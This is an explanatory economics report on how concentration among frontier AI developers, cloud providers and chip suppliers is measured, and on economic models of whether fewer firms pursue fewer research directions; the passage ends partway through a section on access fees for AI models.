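# How market concentration in frontier AI development shapes which futures are pursued

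## How concentrated is frontier AI development?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the organisations that train them. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, also train frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

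Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists usually worry about it because firms without rivals can raise prices. Some people also worry that if a handful of companies choose what AI to build, the methods, uses and long-term goals they pass over may never get a serious try. Whether concentration has that effect is contested, since many rivals can all pursue the same idea and one large company can pursue several. The level of concentration in frontier AI is also unsettled, with published figures ranging from modest concentration to near-monopoly.

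Part of that spread comes from the different stages of supply. Chip firms design and make the processors. Cloud companies put those chips in data centres and rent out compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Frontier developers use compute to train models, and application companies use those models to build products such as coding tools. Some firms work at several stages, which economists call vertical integration. Google, for example, designs its own chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and puts it into Gmail.

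A trajectory is a direction AI takes over years in its methods, its uses and the goals it serves. Ever-larger language models that do office work would be one trajectory, and small models that run on a phone might be another. Variety is the number of distinct directions or products across the whole market. Duplication is several firms spending on the same direction. The number of firms doesn't determine either. If five companies each train a large chatbot by much the same method, the market has one direction and a lot of duplication. A single company can pursue five directions if it runs five different research programmes.

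### Why so few firms train frontier models

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the fullest economic account, starting with developers' costs. A developer pays for pre-training, the long first phase that produces a general model, before it serves any customers. Adapting the model to a field adds a smaller fixed cost for each field. Answering a customer's request costs little by comparison.

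Suppose a firm spends F on pre-training and c on answering each request, and it answers q requests. Its average cost per request is F/q + c. If F is $1 billion and c is one cent (invented numbers), a firm that answers 10 billion requests pays 11 cents for each, and a firm that answers 100 billion pays 2 cents. This is an economy of scale, and it lets the larger firm charge a price that would ruin the smaller one. Developers also benefit from an economy of scope, because the same model can copyedit, check code and plan a holiday, so they can spread F over many industries.

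F has also grown very fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a long-run trend of spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripling every year. More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, reported in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. That sum covers research and serving customers as well as training.

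As a rough estimate, a market can support at most M/F firms, where M is what all sellers together have left after running costs and F is the cost each firm has to recover. If F triples in a year while M only doubles, that maximum falls by a third. Korinek and Vipra see this as a growing push towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. They add that the market may grow as fast as the costs do, and that nobody knows which will grow faster.

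So far revenue has kept up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, growing faster than OpenAI's compute budget. But revenue is not M. The two companies burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, so investors are still paying a good part of F. And because the $105 billion went to only two firms, it is weak evidence that the market has room for a sixth or a seventh.

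Data and talent also push the market toward concentration. High-quality public text is running short, which favours companies with large stores of their own, such as Google with YouTube or Meta with Facebook. Publishers are also restricting access to their text. Korinek and Vipra cite one count in which 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. Developers can make up some of the shortfall with synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, but producing it requires compute. Skilled engineers take years to train and prefer employers with a lot of compute, so a new entrant usually has to pay more to hire them away from the leaders.

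Korinek and Vipra also describe an intelligence feedback loop, in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one sooner and pull further ahead. They think network effects, which helped a few social media companies dominate, are much weaker in AI, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins.

Events since 2023 only partly fit this account. In September 2023 one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had a clear technical lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model ranked among the top three. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how contestable the market was, meaning how easily a new firm could enter and challenge the leaders if it was willing to spend enough. The example looks less encouraging in 2026, because xAI has agreed to rent Anthropic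 all of its first large data centre and part of its second for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Spending got xAI to the frontier, but the company apparently now finds some of its chips more valuable to rent to a competitor than to use itself.

### Putting a number on it

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage market share. The HHI is 10,000 (100²) for a market with a single seller and near zero for a market with many tiny sellers. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

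Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* (2026) gives revenue shares that can be used to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic took 31.4% of the revenue from large language models, OpenAI 29.0%, the next-largest seller 12.1% and Microsoft 7.2%. The squares of these shares are 986, 841, 146 and 52, which add up to 2,025. The smaller named companies, from Tencent at 4.8% down to ByteDance at 0.1%, add about 50 more, so the index is roughly 2,075. Anthropic and OpenAI account for almost nine tenths of it because squaring gives more weight to large shares.

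The index is easier to picture when converted into a count of equally large firms, which is 10,000 divided by the index. The revenue shares then correspond to 4.8 such firms, and the 1,800 threshold to about 5.6.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed or collected the index for many stages of the AI supply chain, and the values vary widely between stages. The last column here shows the conversion just described.

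| Stage | What the shares count | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | usage on one platform, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | supply, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | supply, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | supply | about 10,000 | 1 |

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip. That share alone adds about 8,100 (90²) to the index. Lithography machines print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the ones needed for the most advanced chips. For AI chips themselves, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, 86%, which puts the index at 7,396 or higher. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about competition has focused on the least concentrated part of the chain.

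This seems right for the physical stages, and only very different data would overturn it. The model figure is much less reliable. It is supposed to describe roughly the same market as the Counterpoint revenue shares, but it is little more than half the index calculated from those shares, and it falls below the 1,800 line while that index is above it.

### What the usage figure leaves out

Akimitsu calculated the 1,150 from a single day of traffic, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. The largest provider had 19% and no other reached 16%. This traffic excludes people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud. OpenRouter's customers presumably want to switch between models, so their usage is probably more evenly spread than everyone else's.

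OpenRouter's traffic is unusual. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, drew about 66% of its activity that month, while the named Chinese companies in the Counterpoint table together took under 12% of revenue. Some of that gap must come from price, since open-weight models are cheap to use, and the two sources cover different months. Even so, it is hard to believe that Chinese open-weight models account for two thirds of language model use worldwide. Akimitsu calls the 1,150 figure a proxy, not a census of model use, and anyone who quotes it should include that warning.

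Akimitsu also groups frontier models by their developer's country. By this measure, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized countries. The 2026 value is based on only 23 models released by July, so the value for 2025, the last full year, is safer to use. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,000, equivalent to two and a half equal-sized countries. Both years support the conclusion that nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China.

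Grouping the same kind of count by developer gives a concentration index of around 490 for 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. But the index is based on releases, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as OpenAI's flagship, and calling 164 models from one year "frontier" is generous.

### Entry and prices

A static index can miss how easily the leaders change places. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, tracks changes in the market instead. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47 and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%.

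The brief also tracks the price-performance frontier, the models that give the highest quality available at each price. Over three years the number of developers on it rose from 2 to 8, and a typical stay lasts only a few months. This is evidence of competition, but the eight developers may not all be contenders for the best model, because a company can also reach this frontier by offering the lowest price for a middling model.

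Falling prices can also be a misleading sign of competition. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that the leading developers charged barely more than their running costs, as one expects when rivals sell close substitutes. But the technology was also getting cheaper, and even a monopolist normally passes on part of a fall in costs. The OECD's index measures the price per token, which is a fragment of a word. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens per task than a chatbot does, so a customer's bill can rise while the index falls. The OECD itself describes the market as highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow.

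Open-weight models are one reason for the pressure on prices. In May 2026 Epoch AI described models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality", and in late 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by some months. That lag matters much more to a company that sells the best coding agent than to a hospital that wants a model it can run on its own machines.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

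Compute limits what anyone can train, so it is a natural measure of concentration. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates five developers' compute at the end of 2025, in units of the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
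| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In its earlier article, Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide at that time, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. The five developers would then have used 38% to 51% of the total, and Epoch AI judged that they probably used less than half. OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. The table omits Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the project has so far covered only the largest US-based developers, which it believes had the most compute.

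Epoch AI estimates that five of the largest data centre owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud partners, some of which also train competing models. Google, by contrast, owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but probably less than half of that went to Google DeepMind. The rest went to cloud customers and to work such as choosing which videos to recommend.

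Leading AI developers' share of the world's computing power is likely to rise. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. A deliberately naive projection by Epoch AI assumes that two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing by a third more than everyone else each year. They would then reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Limits on chip production would probably slow their growth before then.

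### Why the measures disagree

The sources disagree mostly because they measure different things. The index is about 2,075 when based on revenue, but lower when based on monthly users. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot April 2026* (2026) lists 1.2 billion users for Meta and 1 billion each for OpenAI and Google, out of roughly 4.8 billion (someone who uses three chatbots is presumably counted three times). These figures give an index of about 1,630, equivalent to about six equal-sized firms. Anthropic ranks first by revenue but has so few users that it is included under "Others". It earns much more per user, and coding tools are a large part of its business. Any revenue measure can understate the use of open-weight models, since a company that downloads one and runs it on its own computers may pay the developer nothing.

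Measured concentration depends just as much on which companies are counted. OpenAI and Anthropic earned about 89% of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups, according to a survey by the news site The Information, as reported by Digital Today. That survey excluded Google, Microsoft and the large Chinese technology companies because they are not start-ups. In the Counterpoint figures, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share is 60%.

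Even a single company's revenue is uncertain. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion, while earlier reports had put it at about $70 billion. It was still around $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). The latest figure for Anthropic is $81 billion, from a newsletter, *AI* (Parekh, 2026). If both numbers are right, Anthropic now earns about 62% of the two companies' combined revenue.

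Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through cloud companies differently, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of what Microsoft took in from selling OpenAI's models. Sales through cloud companies made up roughly $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025. Anthropic's lead is probably real but smaller than 62 to 38.

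Revenue and compute seem to be better guides to competition than OpenRouter traffic or a count of releases, because they more closely reflect what a firm has the resources to do next. By those measures, a few firms lead model development, but no single firm controls it. Several steps in the supply of the chips they depend on are close to monopolies.

The HHI does not measure the variety of directions that companies pursue. If Anthropic dropped Claude, put everything into designing proteins and kept its share of revenue, the market would gain a direction but the HHI would not change. The OECD's count of models, which grew from 22 to 453, has the same limitation, since all 453 take in text and put out text. An index of market shares also misses variety within a company. Google DeepMind trains Gemini and also built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof, which proves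 mathematical theorems, but the index counts it as one company.

Compute data could come closest to measuring variety, because chips could in principle be divided by purpose. More than half of the world's AI compute probably lies outside the five big developers. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model companies, recommendation systems, image and sound generation, biology and robotics as likely uses, but does not estimate how much compute each one takes. Such an estimate would first require deciding when two projects count as different directions. A chatbot and a coding agent that share a training method could reasonably count as one or two, and the measured variety would depend heavily on that choice.

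## Do fewer firms pursue fewer directions?

Economists have modelled the link between the number of firms and the number of research projects since the 1980s. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the reward for success. The answers depend heavily on what a firm earns when a rival also succeeds.

In most of these models, the directions are research projects that take different routes to the same result, such as making an existing product at lower cost. The models therefore apply more to the variety of methods than to the variety of uses or long-term goals.

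### When the number of firms makes no difference

Many early models allowed each firm only one project, so fewer firms meant fewer projects by assumption. Sah and Stiglitz (1987) dropped that restriction in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms* and found conditions under which the total amount of research doesn't depend on the number or size of firms.

Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, restate the model in a simple form. Several firms sell identical products and have the same costs. Each can fund any number of research projects that might lower its costs. Each project has the same, independent chance of success, and there are so many possible projects that two firms never pick the same one. The firms compete on price (Bertrand competition), so two firms with equally low costs undercut each other until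 neither makes a profit. A firm therefore profits only if it succeeds and all its rivals fail.

The total number of projects then satisfies this condition:

πρ(1−ρ)^K ≤ m ≤ πρ(1−ρ)^(K−1)

Here π is the prize (the profit of a firm that alone succeeds), ρ is the chance that a project succeeds, m is the cost of a project, and K is the total number of projects across all firms. The right-hand side is the expected value of the last project, which succeeds with probability ρ and earns the prize only if the other K−1 projects all fail, which has probability (1−ρ)^(K−1). This value must be at least m. The left-hand side is the expected value of one more project. It must not exceed m, or some firm would add that project.

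Suppose the prize is 100, and each project costs 5 and has a 10% chance of success. The first project is worth 100 × 0.1 = 10. Each further project is worth 10% less than the one before, because it becomes more likely that another project also succeeds and spoils the prize. The seventh is worth 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31, which covers its cost. The eighth would be worth only 4.78, so nobody starts it, and K is 7.

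Two firms might run seven projects, four at one and three at the other, while seven firms might run one each. The total is the same because a second success is worthless to a firm whether the first was a rival's or its own. In both cases, the chance that at least one project succeeds is 52%.

This argument applies only when there are at least two firms. A monopolist already profits from the old technology, and a successful project partly replaces that profit, so the monopolist's prize for innovating is usually smaller (Kenneth Arrow's "replacement effect"). If the prize were 80 instead of 100, K would drop from 7 to 5. So even under these assumptions, going from two firms to one could narrow research, although going from seven to two would not.

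In *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms'*, Iidaka (2000) disputed the claim that the strong version of the result holds in a wide range of situations.

### When it does make a difference

The result of the Sah and Stiglitz model depends mainly on the price war. Farrell and colleagues replaced it with Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts. Several firms with the same low costs can then all make a profit, so a success has value even if a rival has succeeded too.

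Adding a firm then has two opposite effects on the total number of projects. Each firm sells less, so it gains less from a cost reduction and runs fewer projects, but more firms run them. In an example from Farrell and colleagues, the price equals 80 minus the total quantity sold, and each project costs 5 and has a 10% chance of cutting the firm's unit cost from 10 to 6. They find that the total number of projects peaks at four firms. Solving their equations, which allow fractions of a project, gives these approximate values.

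| Firms | Projects per firm | Total projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 22.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 11.9 |

Ten firms run only slightly more projects than a monopolist would. The peak at four firms depends on the values chosen for the model. If the demand curve starts at 160 instead of 80, the same equations put the peak at nine or ten firms. The peak therefore can't be compared directly with frontier AI, where the revenue shares are equivalent to about five equal-sized firms. The model is more useful for showing that a market can have too many firms for variety as well as too few, and that a richer market can support more of them.

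More projects are also not always better for society. Farrell and colleagues consider a cartel whose members agree on a price but do their research separately. Adding members can increase the number of projects but reduce welfare, because a firm that finds a cheaper method uses it only for its own share of the market. In the Cournot example, by contrast, welfare keeps rising up to six firms, even after research has peaked, because competition lowers prices.

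Firms can spread their research too widely. Suppose there are two routes to an invention, and a patent on one doesn't block the other. A firm that expects to succeed on one route has a strong reason to pursue the other too, just to keep its rival from patenting it. Society gains nothing from the second success, since the two inventions do the same job.

A large firm may also choose differently because of how it makes decisions. In another model, Farrell and colleagues suppose that only some proposed projects have any chance of working and that managers can't tell for sure which. A proposal has to pass every level of a hierarchy, and each review costs money. In their simulation, one proposal in five is good, and a reviewer approves 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. If a review costs 0.8 and a project costs 5, their equations give about ten projects across the market with no review,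 about eight with one level of review, one with two levels, and none with three or more.

The result depends on the cost of review. If reviews are free, a second level of review leads to more projects, because the firm has better ones to choose from. So larger hierarchies run smaller portfolios only under particular conditions. Concentration could still narrow the range of projects, because in the cartel case firms with a larger market share have a reason to add more levels. A bureaucratic company might also be right to reject most proposals, though that would be hard for it to prove.

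### What a merger does

In 1998 the US Justice Department blocked a merger between the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which would have left the Defense Department with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. Officials feared that two suppliers would try fewer approaches than three. They were less worried about the amount of research money, since most of it came from the Defense Department anyway.

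*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) models this concern. In the model, there are many possible approaches to an innovation, and exactly one will work. All are equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to try. Every firm that tried the right approach gets the innovation, and a firm without it can no longer compete. Letina measures variety as the fraction of approaches that at least one firm tries.

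To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose there are twenty approaches, so each has a 5% chance of being right. A firm earns 100 if it alone has the innovation, 30 if two firms have it, and 12 if three do. If no firm finds it, they all keep selling the old product and earn 12 each in a market of two firms, or 4 each in a market of three.

With three firms, all of them try any approach that costs less than 0.6, which is 5% of 12. Two try an approach that costs between 0.6 and 1.5. Only one tries an approach that costs more than 1.5, and it will pay at most 4.8, which is 5% of the 96 it would gain over the old profit. After a merger, the cheapest approaches have two developers instead of three, so duplication falls. The most any firm will pay also falls, to 4.4, because the old product is now more profitable and there is less to gain from replacing it. No firm tries approaches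 that cost between 4.4 and 4.8 any more.

Letina proves more generally that a merger never raises variety or duplication and may lower both, except when it makes research cheaper, which can offset the loss. Tougher competition among the same number of firms raises variety and lowers duplication. In the example, if two firms with the innovation earned only 10 each, fewer approaches would be worth trying twice. If the old product earned nothing, a firm would pay up to 5 to be the only one trying an approach. A market with few firms that compete hard could therefore have more variety than one with many firms that don't.

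Letina also finds that in a large class of economic models in which firms sell identical products, firms try fewer approaches than would be best for society. He concludes that governments should subsidise approaches with high costs and high potential payoffs.

Gilbert (2019), in *Competition, Mergers, and R&D Diversity*, found that mergers often reduce the number of research projects, but that this effect shrinks quickly as the number of rivals grows. The reduction can be large if an innovation would put big profits of the merging firms at risk. If firms learn a lot from each other's discoveries, a merger can increase research, because the merged firm keeps more of the benefit.

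In *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2019) study firms choosing between different goals, rather than different routes to one goal, and get nearly the opposite of Letina's result. Their firms divide money between two projects, such as drugs for two diseases, one of which is more profitable. Every firm puts too much into the more profitable project because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances of completing that project first. Two firms that merge no longer gain by beating each other to it, so they move money to the less profitable project. The firms outside the merger may move money the other way, but total spending on the less profitable project still rises.

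Consumers gain from this shift if firms capture a smaller share of the benefit from the less profitable project than from the other one, and lose if firms capture a larger share. When firms can also choose how much to spend overall, a merger reduces total spending, though the shift between projects can matter more.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A merger could reduce the number of methods companies try for building a better chatbot while making them slightly more willing to work on something other than chatbots. Anyone who says concentration reduces variety therefore has to specify which kind of variety they mean.

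### Why rivals choose similar projects

In the models of Sah and Stiglitz and of Farrell and colleagues, projects succeed or fail independently. Real projects often succeed or fail together because they rely on the same idea. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) asked whether rivals choose projects whose outcomes are too closely correlated.

In one model, two research teams each pick one project. The more similar the projects are, the more correlated their results. Unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. Under these assumptions, the teams choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society.

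An example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Two labs use the same method, which has a 50% chance of working, and the prize is 100. If the method works, both succeed and split the prize, so each expects to earn 25. Now one lab switches to an unrelated method that also has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one lab succeeds rises from 50% to 75%, which is worth 25 to society. But the lab that switched expects to earn only 37.5, a gain of 12.5. The other 12.5 goes to its rival, which is now more likely to win alone. If the unrelated method costs an extra 20, the switch leaves society 5 better off but the lab 7.5 worse off.

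A company that owned both labs would keep all 25 and fund the unrelated method, so a merger would increase variety in this example. More competition would too, because if five labs used the same method, a lab that left it would gain 20. A handful of rivals may be the worst arrangement for variety, although this depends on how winners split the prize, and Dasgupta and Maskin considered only two teams.

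They also found that, in a large class of cases, rivals choose projects that are too risky, and that they spend too much to improve their chances. So a race can produce research that is both risky and repetitive. They called their conclusion on similarity tentative, but applied it to their own profession, writing that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!" Academic fields often have hundreds of competing teams, which suggests that projects can be too similar even when there are many competitors.

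### Technologies that will pay later

Researchers can also neglect a technology because nobody can sell it yet. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, uses the example of electric cars. For decades nearly all research on cars went into petrol engines, although many people knew that alternatives would one day have a large market. An early improvement to electric cars would have earned little at the time, and somebody else would probably have made a better version before the market arrived.

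In a two-period example, a researcher divides one unit of time between the technology now on sale and an alternative that nobody can sell yet. Spending a share x of the time on a technology gives a chance h(x) of improving it, and an improvement raises its quality from 1 to 1 + λ. The alternative replaces the current technology in the second period with probability p. There is also a probability v that someone else has by then built a better version of the researcher's improvement, in which case the researcher earns nothing more from it.

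Let h(x) = √x, p = 0.5, v = 0.8 and λ = 0.5. An improvement to the current technology pays off immediately. It pays again later if the technology is still in use and nobody has overtaken it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Its total weight is 1.1. An improvement to the alternative pays off only later, with the same probability of 0.1. The researcher does best by dividing the time so that a little more of it would be worth the same on either technology:

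h′(x) × 1.1 = h′(1−x) × 0.1

Here x is the share of time spent on the current technology, and h′ is the extra chance of success from a little more time. If h is a square root, the alternative's share divided by the current technology's share equals the square of the ratio of their weights, (0.1/1.1)² = 1/121. The alternative therefore gets 1/122 of the time, or about 0.8%.

A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's benefits, would also value the better versions that other people build on the researcher's work. Those are worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.6 for either technology, so the weights become 1.7 and 0.7. The ratio of the shares is then (0.7/1.7)² = 0.17, and the alternative gets 14.5% of the researcher's time.

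The gap depends heavily on how fast others make improvements. If v is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the researcher gives the alternative 7.5% and the planner would give it 11.2%. Faster progress makes early work on the alternative more valuable to society but less valuable to the researcher.

In the full model, with many products and many researchers, all the researchers work on current technologies rather than alternatives. If technologies replace each other often enough, moving a few researchers to the alternatives would raise long-run growth. A patent system could fix this in theory by making inventors pay royalties to everyone whose work they built on. Acemoglu considers that impractical because it would require every maker of lasers to pay Einstein or his heirs.

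This argument doesn't depend on there being few firms. Acemoglu proposes a different remedy, which is for researchers to differ from one another. Some may be better at working on the alternative, expect it to arrive sooner, or just like it more. These differences correct part of the problem but don't bring research to the level a planner would choose.

In the two-period example, different beliefs about timing add only a little research on the alternative. Even a researcher who is certain that the alternative will take over (p = 1) spends only 3.8% of their time on it, because somebody else will still probably overtake the work. Enthusiasm for the alternative has a larger effect. If one researcher in ten works only on the alternative and the others each give it 0.8% of their time, it gets 10.7% of all research time. A profit-seeking employer would want to move that enthusiast to the current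 technology, which Acemoglu sees as a possible justification for universities and independent research labs.

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, questioned the assumption that other researchers in a field mainly reduce what an innovator can earn. He suspected that they attract more people to the field, because researchers learn from each other. On this view, electric cars arrived late because too few people worked on batteries for the field to take off. He admitted that this was speculation, but if he is right, spreading a few enthusiasts over many alternatives would achieve little. In his simplified version of the model, the planner puts all research into the alternative, which gives little support to the case for variety. Both economists describe the error as neglect of the future, which variety corrects only in some cases.

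*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) combines data from several studies and suggests that markets can substantially distort the direction of innovation in industrial automation, health care and energy.

### Three causes of narrowness

Research can be narrow because there are few firms, because the market gives firms the same incentives however many there are, or because everyone is racing toward one goal. In all three cases, most of the money goes into one kind of project, so they look much the same from outside. But another firm entering the market would have a different effect in each.

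If few directions are pursued because there are few firms, as in Letina's model or the first rows of the Cournot table, a new firm should bring new directions. Blocking mergers and helping firms to enter are then sensible remedies.

If market incentives are the cause, a new firm faces the same incentives and will probably make the same choice. Adding a firm may even make things worse. In Acemoglu's example, more competitors would plausibly mean a higher v, which makes anyone working on the alternative more likely to lose out. A company that dominated its field for decades could expect to make many of the follow-up improvements itself, so it would have more reason to start early, but it would also have a profitable old product to protect. Subsidies, prizes and non-profit labs address market incentives more directly than competition policy does.

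Whether developers are in the same race depends on what counts as winning. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which language model developers divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Each developer wants its model to beat the others in head-to-head comparisons. The scoring is the same for every developer and gives each capability a fixed weight. Developers that are equally good at turning investment into each capability can all end up with the same mix of strengths, however many developers there are.

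Developers that are good at different things can specialise instead. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in one of two capabilities, and each invests only in its own. But developers with different strengths can still build similar models. In another example, two developers turn investment into capabilities in very different ways, but the scoring puts 65% of the weight on the second capability. That weighting alone leads both to build models that are strong in the second capability and weak in the first, in almost identical proportions.

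Raman and colleagues also looked at data from LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and from OpenRouter. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, which makes their models more alike, but the models kept some of their particular strengths. More developers were close to the top, and usage was more spread out among them. This is evidence against the simple view that a shared leaderboard makes every model the same. But the data cover only differences among language models, and two of these can have distinct strengths in coding and writing even if neither developer tries anything other than a language model.

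Competing firms will pursue a wider range of directions only if someone changes what they are competing for. A new entrant that tries to top the same leaderboard duplicates existing work and perhaps adds a slightly different mix of strengths.

### Which assumptions fit frontier AI?

Of these models, only the one by Raman and colleagues is about AI developers, so matching the others to frontier AI is inference.

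The Sah and Stiglitz assumption that a second success earns nothing fits frontier AI badly. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models of similar quality, and both have revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. They compete on price, but this hasn't eliminated the reward for coming second. The Cournot model, in which the number of firms matters, is therefore a better guide. But nobody has estimated the values that would determine whether frontier AI is on the rising side of the hump.

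Developers' projects are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Developers read the same papers and hire from each other, and an unexpected obstacle to training ever-larger language models would affect all of them at once. Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption that similar projects succeed or fail together seems much closer to the truth. So does their assumption that unusual projects cost more, because existing chips, software and skills suit the usual method.

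Letina's assumption that a firm without the innovation can't compete looks too strong for AI, because 16 developers surpassed the original GPT-4 within fourteen months. He relaxes this assumption later in the article and finds that the structure of his result generally holds. Knowledge also leaks between developers through publications and open-weight models, whereas Letina assumes that it doesn't. Gilbert's result suggests that strong leakage weakens the case against mergers, at least with respect to research.

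The cost of a project probably matters more than any of this. In the first worked example, raising the cost from 5 to 8 cuts the number of projects from 7 to 3, whoever runs them. If the prize rises in the same proportion, from 100 to 160, the number goes back to 7. So higher costs narrow research only if they rise faster than rewards. A small experiment with a new method may be cheap, but finding out whether the method works at the frontier may take billions of dollars of compute. Firms could then pursue many ideas at small scale and very few at large scale, with the number of firms making little difference to either.

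Acemoglu's assumption of rapid replacement fits frontier AI unusually well. A typical stay on the OECD's price-performance frontier lasts only months, which corresponds to a v close to 1 in his model. The model predicts that companies will neglect projects such as an alternative to today's language models that would take five years to become useful. His assumption that researchers expect somebody else to make the next improvement fits less well. Google can reasonably hope to make some of those improvements itself, and it can fund long-term research from its other businesses. A start-up that needs to raise money every year is less able to wait.

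Different beliefs may also be a weaker remedy in AI than in a field of independent scientists. A researcher who disagrees with an employer's plan can leave, but still needs compute to test the alternative. Farrell and colleagues point out that when research inputs are scarce, a firm can expand its own research partly to make those inputs more expensive for its rivals. Even if AI companies don't do this deliberately, their ordinary demand for chips and engineers raises prices for everyone else, including people who want to try something different.

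## How does control of chips, clouds and models limit what others can build?

Most companies that make AI products don't train a frontier model. They pay a model developer for each request their product sends, or they rent chips from a cloud company and run an open-weight model. Either way, a supplier sets some of the conditions the product has to meet.

Suppose a small company plans to use another company's AI model to build an assistant that helps people with a rare disease understand their test results. At the model developer's prices, the assistant may cost more to run than patients can pay. The developer may also forbid medical uses or offer its newest model only to selected partners. The cloud company may have promised its chips to larger customers. Even if the small company gets past all this, patients may never find the assistant because their phones came with a different one.

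If the founder does the sums and gives up, nobody records the loss. The evidence on missing products is therefore mostly indirect.

### Usage fees and access fees

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country whose firms buy AI from a single foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge firms a fee for each unit of AI they use and a fixed fee for access. The firms sell products that differ from one another, and new firms enter until none makes a profit.

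A usage fee raises the cost of everything a firm makes with AI, and customers pay higher prices. An access fee raises the cost of being in business at all, so fewer firms enter. In the model, the number of firms, and so of products, is

N = αY / (σ(F + φ))

Here Y is national income, α is the share of it that households spend on these products, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. F is a firm's other fixed cost, and φ is the access fee. If φ equals F and income stays the same, there are half as many products as with no access fee. The usage fee doesn't appear in the formula and reduces variety only by lowering national income.

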